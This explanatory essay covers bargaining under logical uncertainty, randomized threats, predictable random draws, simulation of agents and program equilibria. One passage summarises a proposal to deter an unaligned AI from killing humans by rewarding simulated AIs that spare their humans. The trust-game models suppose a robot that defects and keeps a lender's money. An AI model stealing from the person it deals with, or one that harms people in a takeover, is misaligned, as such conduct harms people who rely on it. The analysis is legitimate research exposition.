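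Nobody in the discussion settled the matter. When the commenter said he was confused, the reply was "Good, I'm in a similar state." Both thought the problem resembled Newcomb's problem with a predictor weaker than the agent, where using too much information also loses the agent money, but the right choice there seemed clearer to them.

### How much should Clippy pretend not to know?

Dai asked, if Clippy should act on the deal it would have made without knowing the millionth digit, what deal would it have made without knowing that the first digit is odd, or that 1 + 1 = 2?

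On the four-player reading, the players must set aside whatever they disagree about, and the reading sets no limit on what that can be. If Omega had staked the universe on whether 1 + 1 = 2, the impossible pair would be agents who think 1 + 1 is not 2, and the real Clippy would have to set aside the fact that 1 + 1 = 2.

One commenter suggested using what the agent knew when it could first have made a general commitment. For an AI, this is roughly what its programmer knew. A programmer who knows that pi begins with 3 but has never looked up the millionth digit would build a Clippy that hands over control in Dai's problem but keeps it if Omega uses the first digit instead. The "logical prior" in *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* sets what the agent counts as unknown in much the same way.

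This rule gives odd results when the two agents have different programmers, because who gets the universe can depend on which programmer looked up the digit. Suppose Staply's programmer looked it up and Clippy's didn't. Clippy hands over the universe, while Staply risked nothing by agreeing to the deal, because its programmer knew that it would never have to deliver. If only Clippy's programmer had looked, Clippy would keep everything.

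With stakes this lopsided, the agents need very little real ignorance to make the deal. Before Omega acts, if Clippy gives "even" a probability *p*, the swap is better for it when

10^20 × *p* > 10^10 × (1 − *p*)

that is, when *p* is above about one in ten billion. Suppose Clippy has already calculated that the digit is odd but allows a one-in-a-billion chance that it slipped. The swap still offers it 10^11 expected paperclips for slightly less than 10^10. This reason comes from doubt about its own arithmetic, so it requires no concern for impossible worlds. It lasts only until Omega makes the universe, because Clippy then controls one that can make no more than 10^10 paperclips, whether or not its arithmetic was right.

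The threshold also depends on each paperclip being worth as much as the last. One reader noticed that he intuitively valued paperclips this way across quantum branches, but used the logarithm of their number when the uncertainty was about mathematics, a difference he called odd and unjustified. Using the logarithm changes the deal considerably. If 10^20 paperclips are worth 20, 10^10 are worth 10, and none are worth zero, then at even odds the swap is worth 10 and keeping control is worth 5. The swap is then only twice as good, and Clippy should agree to it only if it gives "even" a probability above one third.

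### The same bargain on a coin

If Omega tosses a coin instead, the payoffs are the same, and the winner has just as little to gain from handing over the universe once it sees the result. An updateful Clippy therefore keeps the universe, and an updateless one hands it over if it expects that Staply would do the same after winning.

With a coin, Clippy mostly doesn't have to decide how much to forget. Nobody knew the result until the coin landed, so Clippy can use everything both agents knew just before the toss, including all their mathematics. Two programmers with different tables of the digits of pi would still build agents that agreed about the deal.

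If the coin is quantum and the many-worlds interpretation is right, the other prize is real too. Handing over control then loses 10^10 paperclips on this branch and gains 10^20 on an equally weighted one, provided the Staply there follows the same policy.

A coin anywhere in the process may be enough, as in Nesov's random-position game. One commenter thought Clippy should cooperate even if Omega had searched for a position with an odd digit, as long as a quantum coin had determined whether Omega searched for an odd or an even one.

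### Two people building one AI

In Dai's practical example, two people negotiate over the goals of an AI they are building together. They don't know how capable it will be or how efficiently it will achieve each person's goals, and much of this depends on facts that better reasoners could work out. They could fix a weighted average of their goals now, or give the AI both sets of goals and let it choose the weights by a formal bargaining rule when it knows more. Dai also asked whether they should follow Staply's reasoning and bargain as if they knew even less than they do.

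Suppose Clippy and Staply merge, before they know the digit, into one agent that values a paperclip and a staple equally. The merged agent makes 10^20 staples if the digit is odd and 10^20 paperclips if it is even, so the swap happens automatically and each side expects 5 × 10^19 of its own product. Suppose instead that they wait until they know the digit and then divide the universe's resources equally, as the Nash bargaining solution recommends if they have equal claims. Clippy then gets either 5 × 10^9 or 5 × 10^19 paperclips, for an average of about 2.5 × 10^19. Waiting therefore halves what each side can expect.

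But fixed weights are risky. If staples turned out to be easier to make regardless of the digit, the merged agent would never make a paperclip. Dai was warning of this when he said that weights chosen now would probably look wrong once the facts were known. Anyone who already suspects that the other person's goals are easier to achieve has a good reason to refuse to bargain in pretended ignorance.

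Fixed weights have another problem if the two people disagree about what will happen. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, consider a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values half the cake at 20 and all of it at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever was right, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, more than the 20 from sharing it equally.

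A robot with fixed weights can't carry out this bet, because the color of the cake doesn't change what Alice or Bob wants. Critch and Russell show that the robot must multiply each person's weight by the probability that person had given to what the robot then sees. If the weights start equal and the cake is red, Alice's becomes nine times Bob's, and she gets the whole cake. When both people hold the same beliefs, their relative weights stay fixed, as they did for Clippy and Staply.

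Their robot settles bets by what it observes, whereas Dai's AI might settle them by calculation. The dispute over pi is about whether a calculation should count as an observation.

### Bargains within one person

A reader applied the problem to someone whose own values conflict. The reader argued that without logical uncertainty, the conflicting parts should merge into a single agent with a weighted average of their goals. Dai's problem suggests keeping them separate until the person knows more. Another participant agreed and added that keeping them separate is the safer default, since you shouldn't throw away information before you know whether it matters.

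Dai later applied Staply's reasoning to such a person. According to *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, the part of you that wants the greatest total well-being should once have traded its influence in a universe like ours for influence in universes with far more resources. Perhaps you should now act as if it had. Dai grants that a total utilitarian may reject the argument.

The parties can also be the same person at two different times. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) proposes that if humanity survives the arrival of powerful AI, it should later reward simulated AIs that spare their humans. An AI that can't tell whether it is in such a simulation would have a reason to spare real people. Matolcsi worried that once he and his friends were safe, giving up ten planets to save one would no longer appeal to him, so he wanted to commit beforehand.

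Dai replied that this was only one agent yelling at another. He compared it to a child vowing to spend any future fortune on comic books, a vow the child would ignore as an adult. Matolcsi thought the adult would usually keep a solemn promise to spend one hundred-millionth of the money that way. Dai doubted that the same would hold for future utilitarians, because an extra dollar means little to a rich person today, while they might value every additional planet almost as much as the last. He also said that he no longer fully endorsed updateless decision theory, although he still preferred it to any other specific approach he knew. He wrote that if his future self followed something like it, that would be because it seemed right at the time, not because of an earlier commitment.

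## Random threats and random refusals that an opponent can predict

When bargainers can't agree, one may carry out a threat or turn down an offer, which usually hurts both sides. To limit the damage, a bargainer can follow through on a threat or refusal only some of the time and let a random draw decide when. Whether this works depends on what the other side can find out about the draw, so a die roll and a digit of pi, which the other side may be able to compute, can give very different results at the same odds.

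### Making a threat smaller

In *Randomization of threats and promises* (1959), the economist Thomas Schelling separated two reasons for leaving a decision to chance. In a pure conflict, where one side gains exactly what the other loses, a player randomizes so that the opponent can't anticipate the next move. In bargaining, a player often wants the opponent to anticipate correctly, because an unexpected threat can't deter anyone. A lottery is then useful mainly for dividing things that are otherwise indivisible.

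The argument reappears in Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which applies it to a man who would be content to threaten someone with tear gas but has only a grenade, which would kill them both. The man can scale down his threat to a certain percentage chance of setting off the grenade.

It isn't obvious why he should bother. Someone who makes a promise has to keep it when it works, so an overly generous promise wastes money. But a threat has to be carried out only when it fails, and threatening certain death would probably work at least as well as threatening tear gas. Schelling answers that threats sometimes fail. The threatener may have misjudged what the target wants, or the target may not have understood the threat or may already have committed itself.

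In his model, the target gets 1 if it defies the threat and nothing happens, 0 if it complies, and −*X* if the threatener carries out the threat. The threatener gets 1 if the target complies, 0 if it gets away with defiance, and −*Y* if he carries out the threat. Suppose he will carry it out with probability *r*. The target does better to comply when

(1 − *r*) − *rX* < 0

that is, when *r* is above 1/(1 + *X*). But there is also a probability *P* that the target will defy him whatever he threatens. An effective threat is therefore worth

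(1 − *P*) − *PrY*

to him, and he should choose the smallest *r* that still deters. If *X* and *Y* are both 9 and *P* is 0.2, a certain threat is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, which is worse than making no threat at all. A threat with a probability just above one in ten is worth about 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 9 = 0.62.

A threatener needs a lottery only when the harm can't be divided. If the harm is a fine or a number of lashes, threatening a tenth of it for certain deters as well as threatening a one-in-ten chance of all of it, because the expected harm is the same.

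Threatened harm can also happen before the target has had time to comply. In another of Schelling's examples, a hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver, who speeds up and threatens to kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The hitchhiker won't believe the threat until the driver is already driving dangerously. If the car were safe below sixty and certain to crash at sixty, the driver would have no effective threat. He needs a speed at which a crash is possible but not certain.

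### When the target can work out the result

Suppose a blackmailer can do 100 units of harm and vows to do it with probability 0.1 unless the victim pays 8. The expected harm is 10, so a victim who can't predict the outcome will pay. Now suppose a remote digit of pi decides the outcome, and the blackmailer will harm a victim who refuses only if the digit is 7. A victim who can calculate the digit pays 8 if it is 7 and nothing otherwise, so the blackmailer receives 0.8 on average instead of 8. Randomizing no longer scales down the threat, because this victim knows whether refusing will bring the full harm or none.

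A blackmailer who expects the victim to do the calculation can raise the demand to 80. One time in ten the victim pays it to avoid a certain loss of 100, so the average take is again 8. But this works only if the victim has 80 to give and has done the calculation. A victim who hasn't done it will compare 80 with an expected harm of 10 and refuse, and one time in ten the blackmailer will then have to carry out the harm at a loss to himself.

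A victim who is updateless about logic can still act on the digit. If the victim is going to pay at all, the policy that looks best beforehand is to calculate the digit and pay only if it is a 7.

Raising the demand doesn't help in another of Schelling's games. Colin chooses left or right, then Rowena chooses up or down, but she can commit herself before he chooses. The table lists her score first.

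| | Colin goes left | Colin goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Rowena goes up | 2, 4 | 1, 1 |
| Rowena goes down | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If Rowena makes no commitment, she will go down whatever Colin does, so he goes right and she gets 2. If she commits to going up, he goes left and she still gets 2. She does better by committing to a lottery that sends her down with probability just under 0.6. Colin then slightly prefers left, so she averages almost 2.6.

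If the lottery uses a digit that Colin can calculate, he goes left when the digit means she will go up and right when it means she will go down. She gets 2 either way, so she gains nothing from the commitment, while his average rises from 1.6 to 2.8.

Schelling also considers threats of war, where the harm is so great that an opponent may not believe anyone would inflict it deliberately. A government that says it *may* go to war admits that it is free not to. He imagines giving the decision to a black box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day. Each spin has a small, known probability of starting a total war, and nobody can stop the box until the Russians comply. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, lists manipulating risk as one of three ways to make a commitment credible, along with reducing your own freedom of action and changing your future payoffs.

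For Schelling, the chance in such a threat could come from an accident, a third party or a decision process that nobody fully understands, as long as neither side can entirely control it. But lack of control isn't enough if the opponent can predict the outcome, as with digits of pi. Suppose the box carries a 1% risk of war each week. If it uses a roulette wheel, each week of delay exposes the Russians to another 1% risk, so they have a reason to give way now. If it uses digits of pi that they can calculate, they know in which week it will start the war. The average wait for a one-in-a-hundred event is 100 weeks, so on average they can hold out for nearly two years without any risk.

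A threatener that updates on its computations but not on its observations has a further difficulty if it stakes a threat on a digit. In the earlier case, a certain threat was worth −1 and a one-in-ten threat was worth 0.62. If the agent stakes the threat on a die, it still judges its policy by the value before the roll, so it carries out the threat when the roll requires it. If it stakes the threat on a digit and then calculates that the digit requires harm, it judges the policy as if the harm had been certain from the start, and it backs out. A target that foresees this can ignore the threat.

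### Refusing an unfair offer some of the time

The weaker party in a bargain can use a lottery too. In the Ultimatum Game, a proposer suggests how to split $10 and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. *Ultimatum Game* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes a rule for responders whose proposers can predict them.

Suppose the responder thinks that $5 each is fair. If it accepts any offer, a proposer who knows this will offer $1. If it refuses everything below $5, it will get nothing from a proposer who honestly thinks that $4.99 is fair. Yudkowsky therefore suggests that it accept an offer of *q* dollars, where *q* is less than 5, with probability

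(5 / (10 − *q*))^1.01

For an offer of $4, this is just under 5/6. The proposer would keep $6 if the offer were accepted, so its expected payoff is just under $5, and it gains nothing by asking for more than half. The exponent of 1.01 makes that payoff fall slightly with each extra dollar the proposer asks for. Yudkowsky presents the rule as an informal suggestion and says that nobody has derived it from a decision theory.

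The table compares the rule with acceptance rates from one experiment on people.

| Offer | Chance of accepting under the rule | Proposer's average | People who accept | Proposer's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | 96% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 83% | $4.98 | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 71% | $4.97 | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 62% | $4.96 | 27% | $2.16 |
| $1 | 55% | $4.95 | 20% | $1.80 |

People reject very low offers much more often than the rule prescribes. But those who scored well on a test of reflective thinking accepted $4 92% of the time, so a proposer facing them would average $5.52 by keeping $6.

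The proposer was uncertain because they didn't know who was on the other side, since most of these people presumably didn't toss a coin. That kind of uncertainty has a weakness, because the proposer's best offer also depends on how other people respond. Suppose you accept $3 with a probability of 70%, which gives the proposer $4.90 on average. If more than one person in 14 would accept it with a probability of 90%, a proposer who can't tell you apart from them should offer everyone $3. Yudkowsky suggests that this could justify treating low offers harshly.

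Now suppose the responder follows the rule for an offer of $4 but makes the draw with digits of pi that the proposer can calculate. The proposer asks for $6 when the responder will accept, which happens about five times in six, and offers an even split otherwise. It averages

5/6 × $6 + 1/6 × $5 = $5.83

and the responder gets the remaining $4.17. The lottery was supposed to make greed unprofitable, but the proposer now asks for more only when it knows that it will get it.

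The proposer can do better still if it isn't limited to asking for $6. Suppose the responder uses the digits to pick one number between 0 and 1, and accepts any offer whose chance of acceptance is above that number. The proposer can keep $9 if the number is below 5/9, $8 if it is between 5/9 and 5/8, and so on. It averages about $7.73 and leaves the responder $2.27. If the responder uses separate digits for each possible offer, the proposer is more likely to find a greedy one that will be accepted, and its average rises to about $8.33.

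A responder in this position would do better to refuse every offer below $5. This policy works against a proposer who only wants as much as it can get, but it brings back the problem of honest disagreement about what is fair.

Proposers can use the same rule against greedy responders. Suppose somebody sends a robot that refuses anything less than $9. Yudkowsky advises offering it $9 at most 55% of the time, so that its builder can't expect more than $5. But a builder who can calculate the proposer's random draw will send the greedy robot only when it will be offered $9, and an ordinary negotiator otherwise, for an average of about 0.55 × $9 + 0.45 × $5 = $7.20.

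An agent can respond to some unfair bargains without a random draw. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), Yudkowsky proposed accepting an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would under a fair one. His example is a prisoner's dilemma played four times, in which each side scores 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if neither ever does. An agent following this rule refuses if the other side insists on 14 for itself and 9 for the agent. But the agent can safely accept 10 for itself and 11 for the other side, because the other side's unfair demand has left it with less than the fair 12.

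Such a settlement costs the greedy side a fixed amount, so it has no random result to predict. A threatener can replace a lottery with a smaller fine for the same reason. The responder in the Ultimatum Game can only accept or refuse, but if it could accept the $4 and destroy $1.02 of the proposer's $6, the proposer would be left with the same $4.98 for certain, however well it could calculate.

### Foreseeing a draw and checking it

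In *Probabilistic Negotiation*, an employee describes using such a lottery at work. Before his annual review, he told his boss how likely he was to stay after each possible rating. The chance was 100% for the highest rating, 90% for an average one, 70% for a below-average one and 50% if the company put him on a performance improvement plan. He got an average rating, rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die and stayed.

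The employee's boss didn't see the roll. The employee explained that if he had rolled badly, he wouldn't have wanted to reveal that he was looking for another job. But this meant the boss couldn't tell whether the employee had rolled at all. Someone who never intended to leave could have published the same probabilities and stayed whatever happened.

Nobody can predict the result of a private physical draw, but other agents cannot check it either. A responder who claims to follow Yudkowsky's rule has a reason to cheat once it receives a $4 offer, because always accepting is worth more than accepting 83% of the time. An honest responder would accept 16 such offers in a row about 5% of the time, so a proposer may need a long record to detect cheating, and in a single bargain it has no record.

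The threatener has the same temptation, because carrying out the threat will hurt him. He may roll the die in private and announce that it came up safe. Schelling's black box avoids this by making the draw and acting on the result itself, so the outcome doesn't depend on his report.

If the responder instead uses a named digit of pi, anyone with enough computing power can confirm that it did what the digit required, but they may also be able to calculate the digit before making an offer. Schelling described a similar dilemma, in which a country may have to demonstrate a weapon to prove that it can carry out a threat, but the demonstration may help the enemy prepare a defense. Likewise, an agent that shows its program to prove it is bound by a digit also reveals which digit to calculate.

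The unpredictability can come from sources other than quantum physics. In *Cheating Omega*, a player uses quantum dice against the predictor in Newcomb's problem, but the argument may work with any dice whose rolls the predictor can't foresee. In a bargain, the important question is who can predict, check or bias the draw.

| Source | Who can foresee it? | Who can check it later? | Who can bias it? |
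|---|---|---|---|
| Private die | Nobody | Only its owner | Its owner, by lying about the roll |
| Named digit of pi | Anyone able to calculate it in time | Anyone able to calculate it | Whoever names the digit, by looking it up first |
| Pseudorandom numbers from a sealed seed | Its owner, and anyone who can break the generator or the seal | Everyone, once the owner reveals the seed | Its owner, by trying several seeds before sealing one |
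| Named future lottery | Nobody, until the draw | Everyone | Whoever runs the lottery |

A *seed* is a short random number from which a program produces a long sequence of numbers that look random. The employee had offered to give his boss a digital fingerprint of a seed in advance, so that the boss could later confirm which numbers the seed had produced, but the boss didn't think this was necessary.

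Sealing the seed prevents its owner from changing it, but doesn't show that the owner chose it fairly. Suppose a threatener wants to appear to run a one-in-ten risk of doing harm on each of 20 occasions without ever doing any. About 12% of seeds give 20 safe results in a row, so he can expect to find one to seal after about eight tries. He can't do this if the draw also depends on a number that the target supplies after he has sealed the seed, as in coin flipping by telephone.

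A public lottery can give a draw that is both unpredictable and verifiable, but only if the proposer makes its offer before the lottery and the responder answers afterwards. If the proposer can wait for the winning numbers, it can use them just as it would use the digits of pi and average $7.73 again.

These safeguards would be useless in a pure conflict, where only secrecy matters. A goalkeeper doesn't care whether the striker chose a side by an honest toss, and the striker has no reason to prove it. Schelling points out that secrecy has to cover the whole process of choosing, including how a player records the choice, communicates it and prepares to act on it. Choosing the time of an attack at random doesn't help if the enemy reads the order or sees the tanks moving.

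### How many coins a long game needs

True random numbers may be scarce, and a player may need them for many rounds. Budinich and Fortnow (2011), in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*, studied this problem in the simplest game of pure conflict. Rowena and Colin each choose heads or tails. Rowena wins a point from Colin if they match, and he wins one from her if they don't. In the only equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone, both toss a fair coin every round. Each player therefore needs *n* random bits, one per toss, to play *n* rounds.

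Budinich and Fortnow showed that the players can't skip many coin tosses without becoming exploitable. An approximate equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than γ a round by changing strategy, exists if and only if both have (1 − γ)*n* random bits for *n* rounds. If Colin has only 900 bits for 1,000 rounds, Rowena can win at least 100 points on average by working out his more likely move each round and matching it. Hubáček, Naor and Ullman (2015) extended the result to players who use biased coins in *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?*

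Biased coins are a particularly bad way to save random bits. A coin that lands heads 60% of the time uses about 0.97 of a bit per toss, but it lets Rowena win 0.2 points a round on average. Over 1,000 rounds, Colin would save about 29 bits and lose 200 points. He could save the same number of bits and lose only 29 points by tossing fair coins for 971 rounds and being completely predictable for the other 29.

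Hubáček and colleagues proved a similar result for every two-player game of pure conflict. If a player needs a certain number of random bits for an equilibrium of one round, they need at least *n* times as many for an equilibrium of *n* rounds. If the player falls short by a fixed fraction, an opponent with unlimited computing power can win more than the fair amount per round, by a margin that doesn't shrink as the game gets longer.

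By this measure, a named stretch of pi contains no randomness. Colin could instead start at a secret position chosen at random from the first million digits, but that gives him only about 20 bits. If he plays heads on odd digits and tails on even ones, Rowena can compare his moves with a table of pi. After 20 or so rounds, very few starting positions will still fit, and she can soon predict the rest of the game.

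The result is different if neither player has unlimited computing power and cryptographers' usual assumptions hold. A *pseudorandom generator* turns a short random seed into a long sequence that no efficient program can predict more than negligibly better than chance. Colin can then play a long game with a few truly random bits, because Rowena can't recover his seed in time. Such generators exist if and only if there are one-way functions, like the one in Blum's simplest method for tossing a coin by telephone. When Hubáček and colleagues wrote, nobody had proved that one-way functions exist.

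They also showed that if one-way functions don't exist and the number of random bits Colin uses grows more slowly than the number of rounds, Rowena can efficiently exploit him. She plays safely while she learns about his seed from his moves, and once she can predict him well enough, she plays the best reply to the move she expects. The proof guarantees her this advantage in only one round, so her average gain per round may become very small in a long game. Whether an efficient player could always win a fixed amount per round was still an open question.

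Games that mix conflict with common interest can need far fewer coins. Hubáček and colleagues add two moves to matching pennies, "cooperate" and "punish". If both players cooperate, each gets 3 points. A player who chooses heads or tails while the other cooperates gets 6, but the other can then punish, which holds the defector to −3 or less in each remaining round.

In a game of 1,000 rounds, both players can cooperate 999 times and each toss a coin only in the last round. A player who cheats gains 3 points once and then loses at least 3 to the punishment, so neither has a reason to cheat. They need the coin in the last round because cheating there can't be punished later. One random bit per player is enough for a game of any length.

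This works only if each player believes that the other would punish, even though punishing also hurts the punisher. Hubáček and colleagues note that an equilibrium can depend on threats that aren't credible. Their single-round game has only one equilibrium, so if the players believe only threats that the other would want to carry out when the time came, cooperation breaks down in the last round and therefore in every earlier one. They would then need to toss a coin in all 1,000 rounds.

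## Private, predictable and shared randomness between transparent agents

If a player is a computer program, an opponent who has its code can run it before the game to see what it does. How much the opponent learns depends on where the program gets its random numbers. Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues proved several results about this in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2025).

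In one model, Bob sends a robot to play for him against Alice. Alice can pay a fixed cost to simulate the robot and then choose her best reply to what she learns. If she can predict the robot's random numbers, the simulation shows her the exact action it will take. Otherwise, it shows her only how likely each action is.

Suppose the game is rock-paper-scissors and the robot uses a built-in random number generator to play each move a third of the time. If Alice can predict the generator, she wins every time. If she can't, she pays to learn only that all three moves are equally likely, which doesn't help her. A remote digit of pi is predictable here only if Alice can calculate it.

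The timing of the draw also matters. Bob could instead build three robots that always play rock, paper and scissors respectively, and pick one at random. Even if he uses a quantum measurement to pick, Alice learns the exact move from either kind of simulation, because the draw is over before she gets the code.

### Trusting a robot with $100,000

Bob's robot now asks Alice to lend it $100,000. If she does and it cooperates, they split a profit of $40,000. If it defects, it keeps her money. If she walks out instead, neither gets anything. Without simulation, Bob has no reason to send a robot that cooperates, so Alice walks out.

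Suppose Alice can learn the robot's exact action for $2,000. She won't simulate every time, because if Bob always cooperated she could save the $2,000 by trusting him blindly, and he would then start to defect. In 2023, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, worked out where games like this settle. If Bob sends a defecting robot with probability *d*, Alice's options are worth, in thousands of dollars:

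- Trust blindly: 20(1 − *d*) − 100*d*
- Simulate, and trust only if the robot will cooperate: 20(1 − *d*) − 2

Alice does equally well by simulating the robot or trusting it blindly when its chance of defecting, *d*, is 2%. Bob gets $20,000 from a cooperating robot whether or not Alice simulates it, and $100,000 from a defecting one only if she trusts it blindly, so he is indifferent between the two when she trusts blindly one time in five. Alice then averages $17,600 and Bob $20,000, and both do better than when she walks out.

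If the price of simulation falls to $1,000, Alice still simulates 80% of the time, because that rate keeps Bob indifferent, but he defects 1% of the time instead of 2%. Being able to simulate doesn't guarantee cooperation. If Alice expects the robot to defect more than 90% of the time, simulating isn't worth $2,000, so she walks out as before.

Now suppose that Alice can learn only the probability *p* that the robot will cooperate. Trusting it is worth

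20*p* − 100(1 − *p*) = 120*p* − 100

to her. If Bob's robot always cooperates, he can replace it with one that cooperates 99% of the time, and Alice will still trust it after simulating it. He can keep lowering *p* in this way. At 85%, trusting the robot earns her just enough to cover the $2,000. But she has already spent that money when she decides whether to trust the robot, so she will go on trusting it until *p* reaches 100/120, or about 83.3%.

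At that point Bob averages about $33,300 when Alice trusts him, while she averages nothing and has paid $2,000 for the simulation. She therefore has no reason to simulate. If she doesn't, Bob has no reason to cooperate at all, and she walks out.

Bob can't profit from lowering *p* when Alice learns the exact action, because she walks out whenever she simulates the robot and sees that it will defect. He therefore wants her to be able to predict his robot. The simplest way is to send one that uses no randomness, but he has to convince her that it has no hidden quantum generator.

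Kovařík and colleagues prove a more general version of this failure. In a game where the robot sees Alice's move before it acts, letting her learn only the robot's probabilities never makes both sides better off, provided the robot never picks a response when another would be better for both. Bob can always make the robot just cooperative enough that Alice gets no more than she could have guaranteed herself, so she won't pay to simulate it.

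### Partial trust and passwords

Alice can do better if she can trust the robot partially. For example, she might register her business in a country with higher taxes and safer banks, where she would earn less but the robot could steal less. The robot can't tell whether she has done this. The table gives the payoffs in thousands of dollars. If she walks out, both still get nothing.

| | Alice trusts fully | Alice trusts partially |
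|---|---|---|
| Robot cooperates | Each gains 20 | Each gains 10 |
| Robot defects | Alice loses 100 and Bob gains 100 | Alice loses 25 and Bob gains 25 |

Partial trust is worth 35*p* − 25 to Alice, so she prefers full trust only when *p* is above 75/85, or about 88.2%. Bob averages about $29,400 if he lowers *p* only that far, but about $11,800 if he lowers it any further, because she then switches to partial trust. He therefore stops at that threshold, where trusting him is still worth about $5,900 to Alice, which is enough to make a $2,000 simulation worthwhile.

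In the resulting equilibrium, Bob sends the 88.2% robot 92% of the time and a robot that always defects 8% of the time. Alice simulates about 31% of the time and otherwise trusts partially. She averages about $3,400 and Bob about $17,200.

This works because partial trust gives Alice a better ratio of gain to risk, 10 to 25 instead of 20 to 100. If she could only lend half as much on the same terms, partial trust would be worth 60*p* − 50 to her. That reaches zero at *p* = 83.3%, the same as full trust, so Bob would again lower *p* all the way to 83.3%.

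In some games, Alice and Bob can cooperate only if Alice can't predict exactly what Bob will do. Suppose Bob must keep his share of the profits in a password-protected account. If Alice can simulate his exact actions, she can learn the password and empty the account. Bob foresees this and refuses to deal with her, which leaves them both worse off than if Alice had walked out. If she can learn only the probabilities of his actions, a random password is safe and they can still make the partial-trust bargain.

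Bob would therefore like Alice to be able to predict whether he will cooperate, but not what his password is.

### Programs that read each other's code

Alice could simulate Bob's robot, but it couldn't simulate her. In a *program game*, by contrast, every player submits a program that can read the others' code before it acts. A *program equilibrium*, a term Moshe Tennenholtz coined in 2004, is a set of programs in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

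AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, a podcast interview from February 2026, illustrates the idea with a prisoner's dilemma. Each of two players can take $1 or give the other $3. Taking the dollar is better whatever the other does, so in the ordinary game they each end up with $1 instead of $3. If both instead submit a program that gives when the other program is identical to it and takes otherwise, they each get $3, and a player who submits anything else gets at most $1. But an extra space in one copy makes both programs take the dollar.

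A program can avoid this problem by looking for a proof that the other program will cooperate, and cooperating if it finds one. Two such programs cooperate if they search for long enough, by a version of Löb's theorem. Neither needs randomness. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) checks results of this kind by computer and also studies programs that receive only partial information about each other. In its prisoner's dilemma experiments, more information made more cooperation possible.

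But it may be hard to prove anything about a large neural network, and simulating one is easier. The obvious program simulates its opponent and copies its action. If both players submit this program, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever stops. Oesterheld's 2019 solution is a program that cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result.

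Two of these programs always cooperate with each other, because one of the nested simulations eventually cooperates without running another simulation, and each program above it copies that. If ε is 5%, this takes 19 simulations on average. A player who cheats loses money on average. If their program takes the dollar 10% of the time, they gain 10 cents but lose 28.5 cents, because the other program copies the move it simulates and so takes the dollar almost 10% of the time too.

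With three players, each program would simulate both of the others, so new simulations can start faster than existing ones finish. If ε is 5%, about 95% of games never end.

### Giving everyone the same random numbers

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this by treating a program's randomness as part of its input. Each program receives an endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1. If the first number is below ε, the program acts at once. Otherwise it removes numbers from the front of the list and simulates all the programs, including itself, on the remaining numbers.

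Suppose ε is 0.1 and the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.08. The real programs start at 0.62, which is above ε, so they simulate every program starting at 0.35 and at 0.08. The programs that start at 0.08 act immediately, because 0.08 is below ε. Those that start at 0.35 receive the results from 0.08 before acting, and the real programs receive the results of both simulated rounds. All the simulations stop at the same number, however many players there are.

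The programs are in effect playing a simulated repeated game in which only the last round is real. A simulated program can't distinguish its round from the real one, because it has no access to the random numbers that came before its own. It therefore has to act as if later rounds might follow in which others could punish it.

If all the players receive the same list, they all simulate the same history. Cooper and colleagues prove that programs of this kind can then sustain any average payoffs the players could achieve together, as long as each player gets strictly more than the worst the others can force on them. Game theorists call this kind of result a *folk theorem*.

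Their example is a game for three pirates with 30 gold pieces. If they all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate can also defect and try to run off with 14. Only the first two defectors in numerical order succeed, and everyone else gets nothing. The third option is to hire a lawyer. A single lawyer can't stop a defector and costs his client a gold piece if nobody defects, but if two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9 whatever the third pirate does.

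So any two pirates can hold the third to 9 or less. Since 10 is more than 9, the theorem implies that the pirates can sustain full cooperation with a shared list.

### Why cheating on a private draw is hard to punish

If each player has a private list, a program has to simulate the others using its own numbers, which aren't the ones they will use. A simpler game shows why this is a problem. Alice has $3, which she can keep or send to Bob. If she sends it, it doubles to $6, and Bob can return $4 or keep everything.

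Suppose Alice's program simulates Bob's once and sends the money only if the simulated Bob returns $4. If Bob's program always returns it, he gets $2. But if it is greedy with probability *q*, using a private draw, then the simulation and the real run are independent. Bob averages

(1 − *q*)(2 + 4*q*)

which is $2.25 when *q* is 1/4. He profits whenever the simulation looks honest and the real run is greedy.

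Alice can stop this by simulating Bob twice with separate random draws and sending the money only if he is honest both times. Being greedy a quarter of the time would then earn him only about $1.69. If she could run his program on the same draw it would use in the real game, one simulation would be enough.

With three players, one punisher may also notice cheating that the other misses. Oesterheld told AXRP that this explains much of what simulation-based programs cannot achieve with private randomness. If Pirate 1 cheats 10% of the time and the other two each notice independently 10% of the time, they both notice in only 1% of games. Punishing her with lawyers takes both of them, so she usually gets away with it.

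The other pirates could also punish her by defecting, which doesn't require them to act together. This works against rare cheating but fails if she cheats 75% of the time. The table shows how many gold pieces she gets on average when ε is close to zero, compared with 10 for honest play.

| How the other two punish | She cheats 10% of the time | She cheats 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Defecting, private lists | 8.69 | 10.66 |
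| Hiring lawyers, private lists | 10.39 | 10.75 |
| Hiring lawyers, shared list | 9.90 | 9.25 |

Pirate 1 bases her decision on the number just after the stopping point in the list, so that the others can't catch her by simulating many rounds. That number is the same in every round Pirate 2 simulates, so he sees her cheat in all of them or in none. With private lists, Pirate 2, Pirate 3 and the real Pirate 1 each look at a different number. With a shared list, all three look at the same number, so Pirates 2 and 3 both hire lawyers exactly when she cheats.

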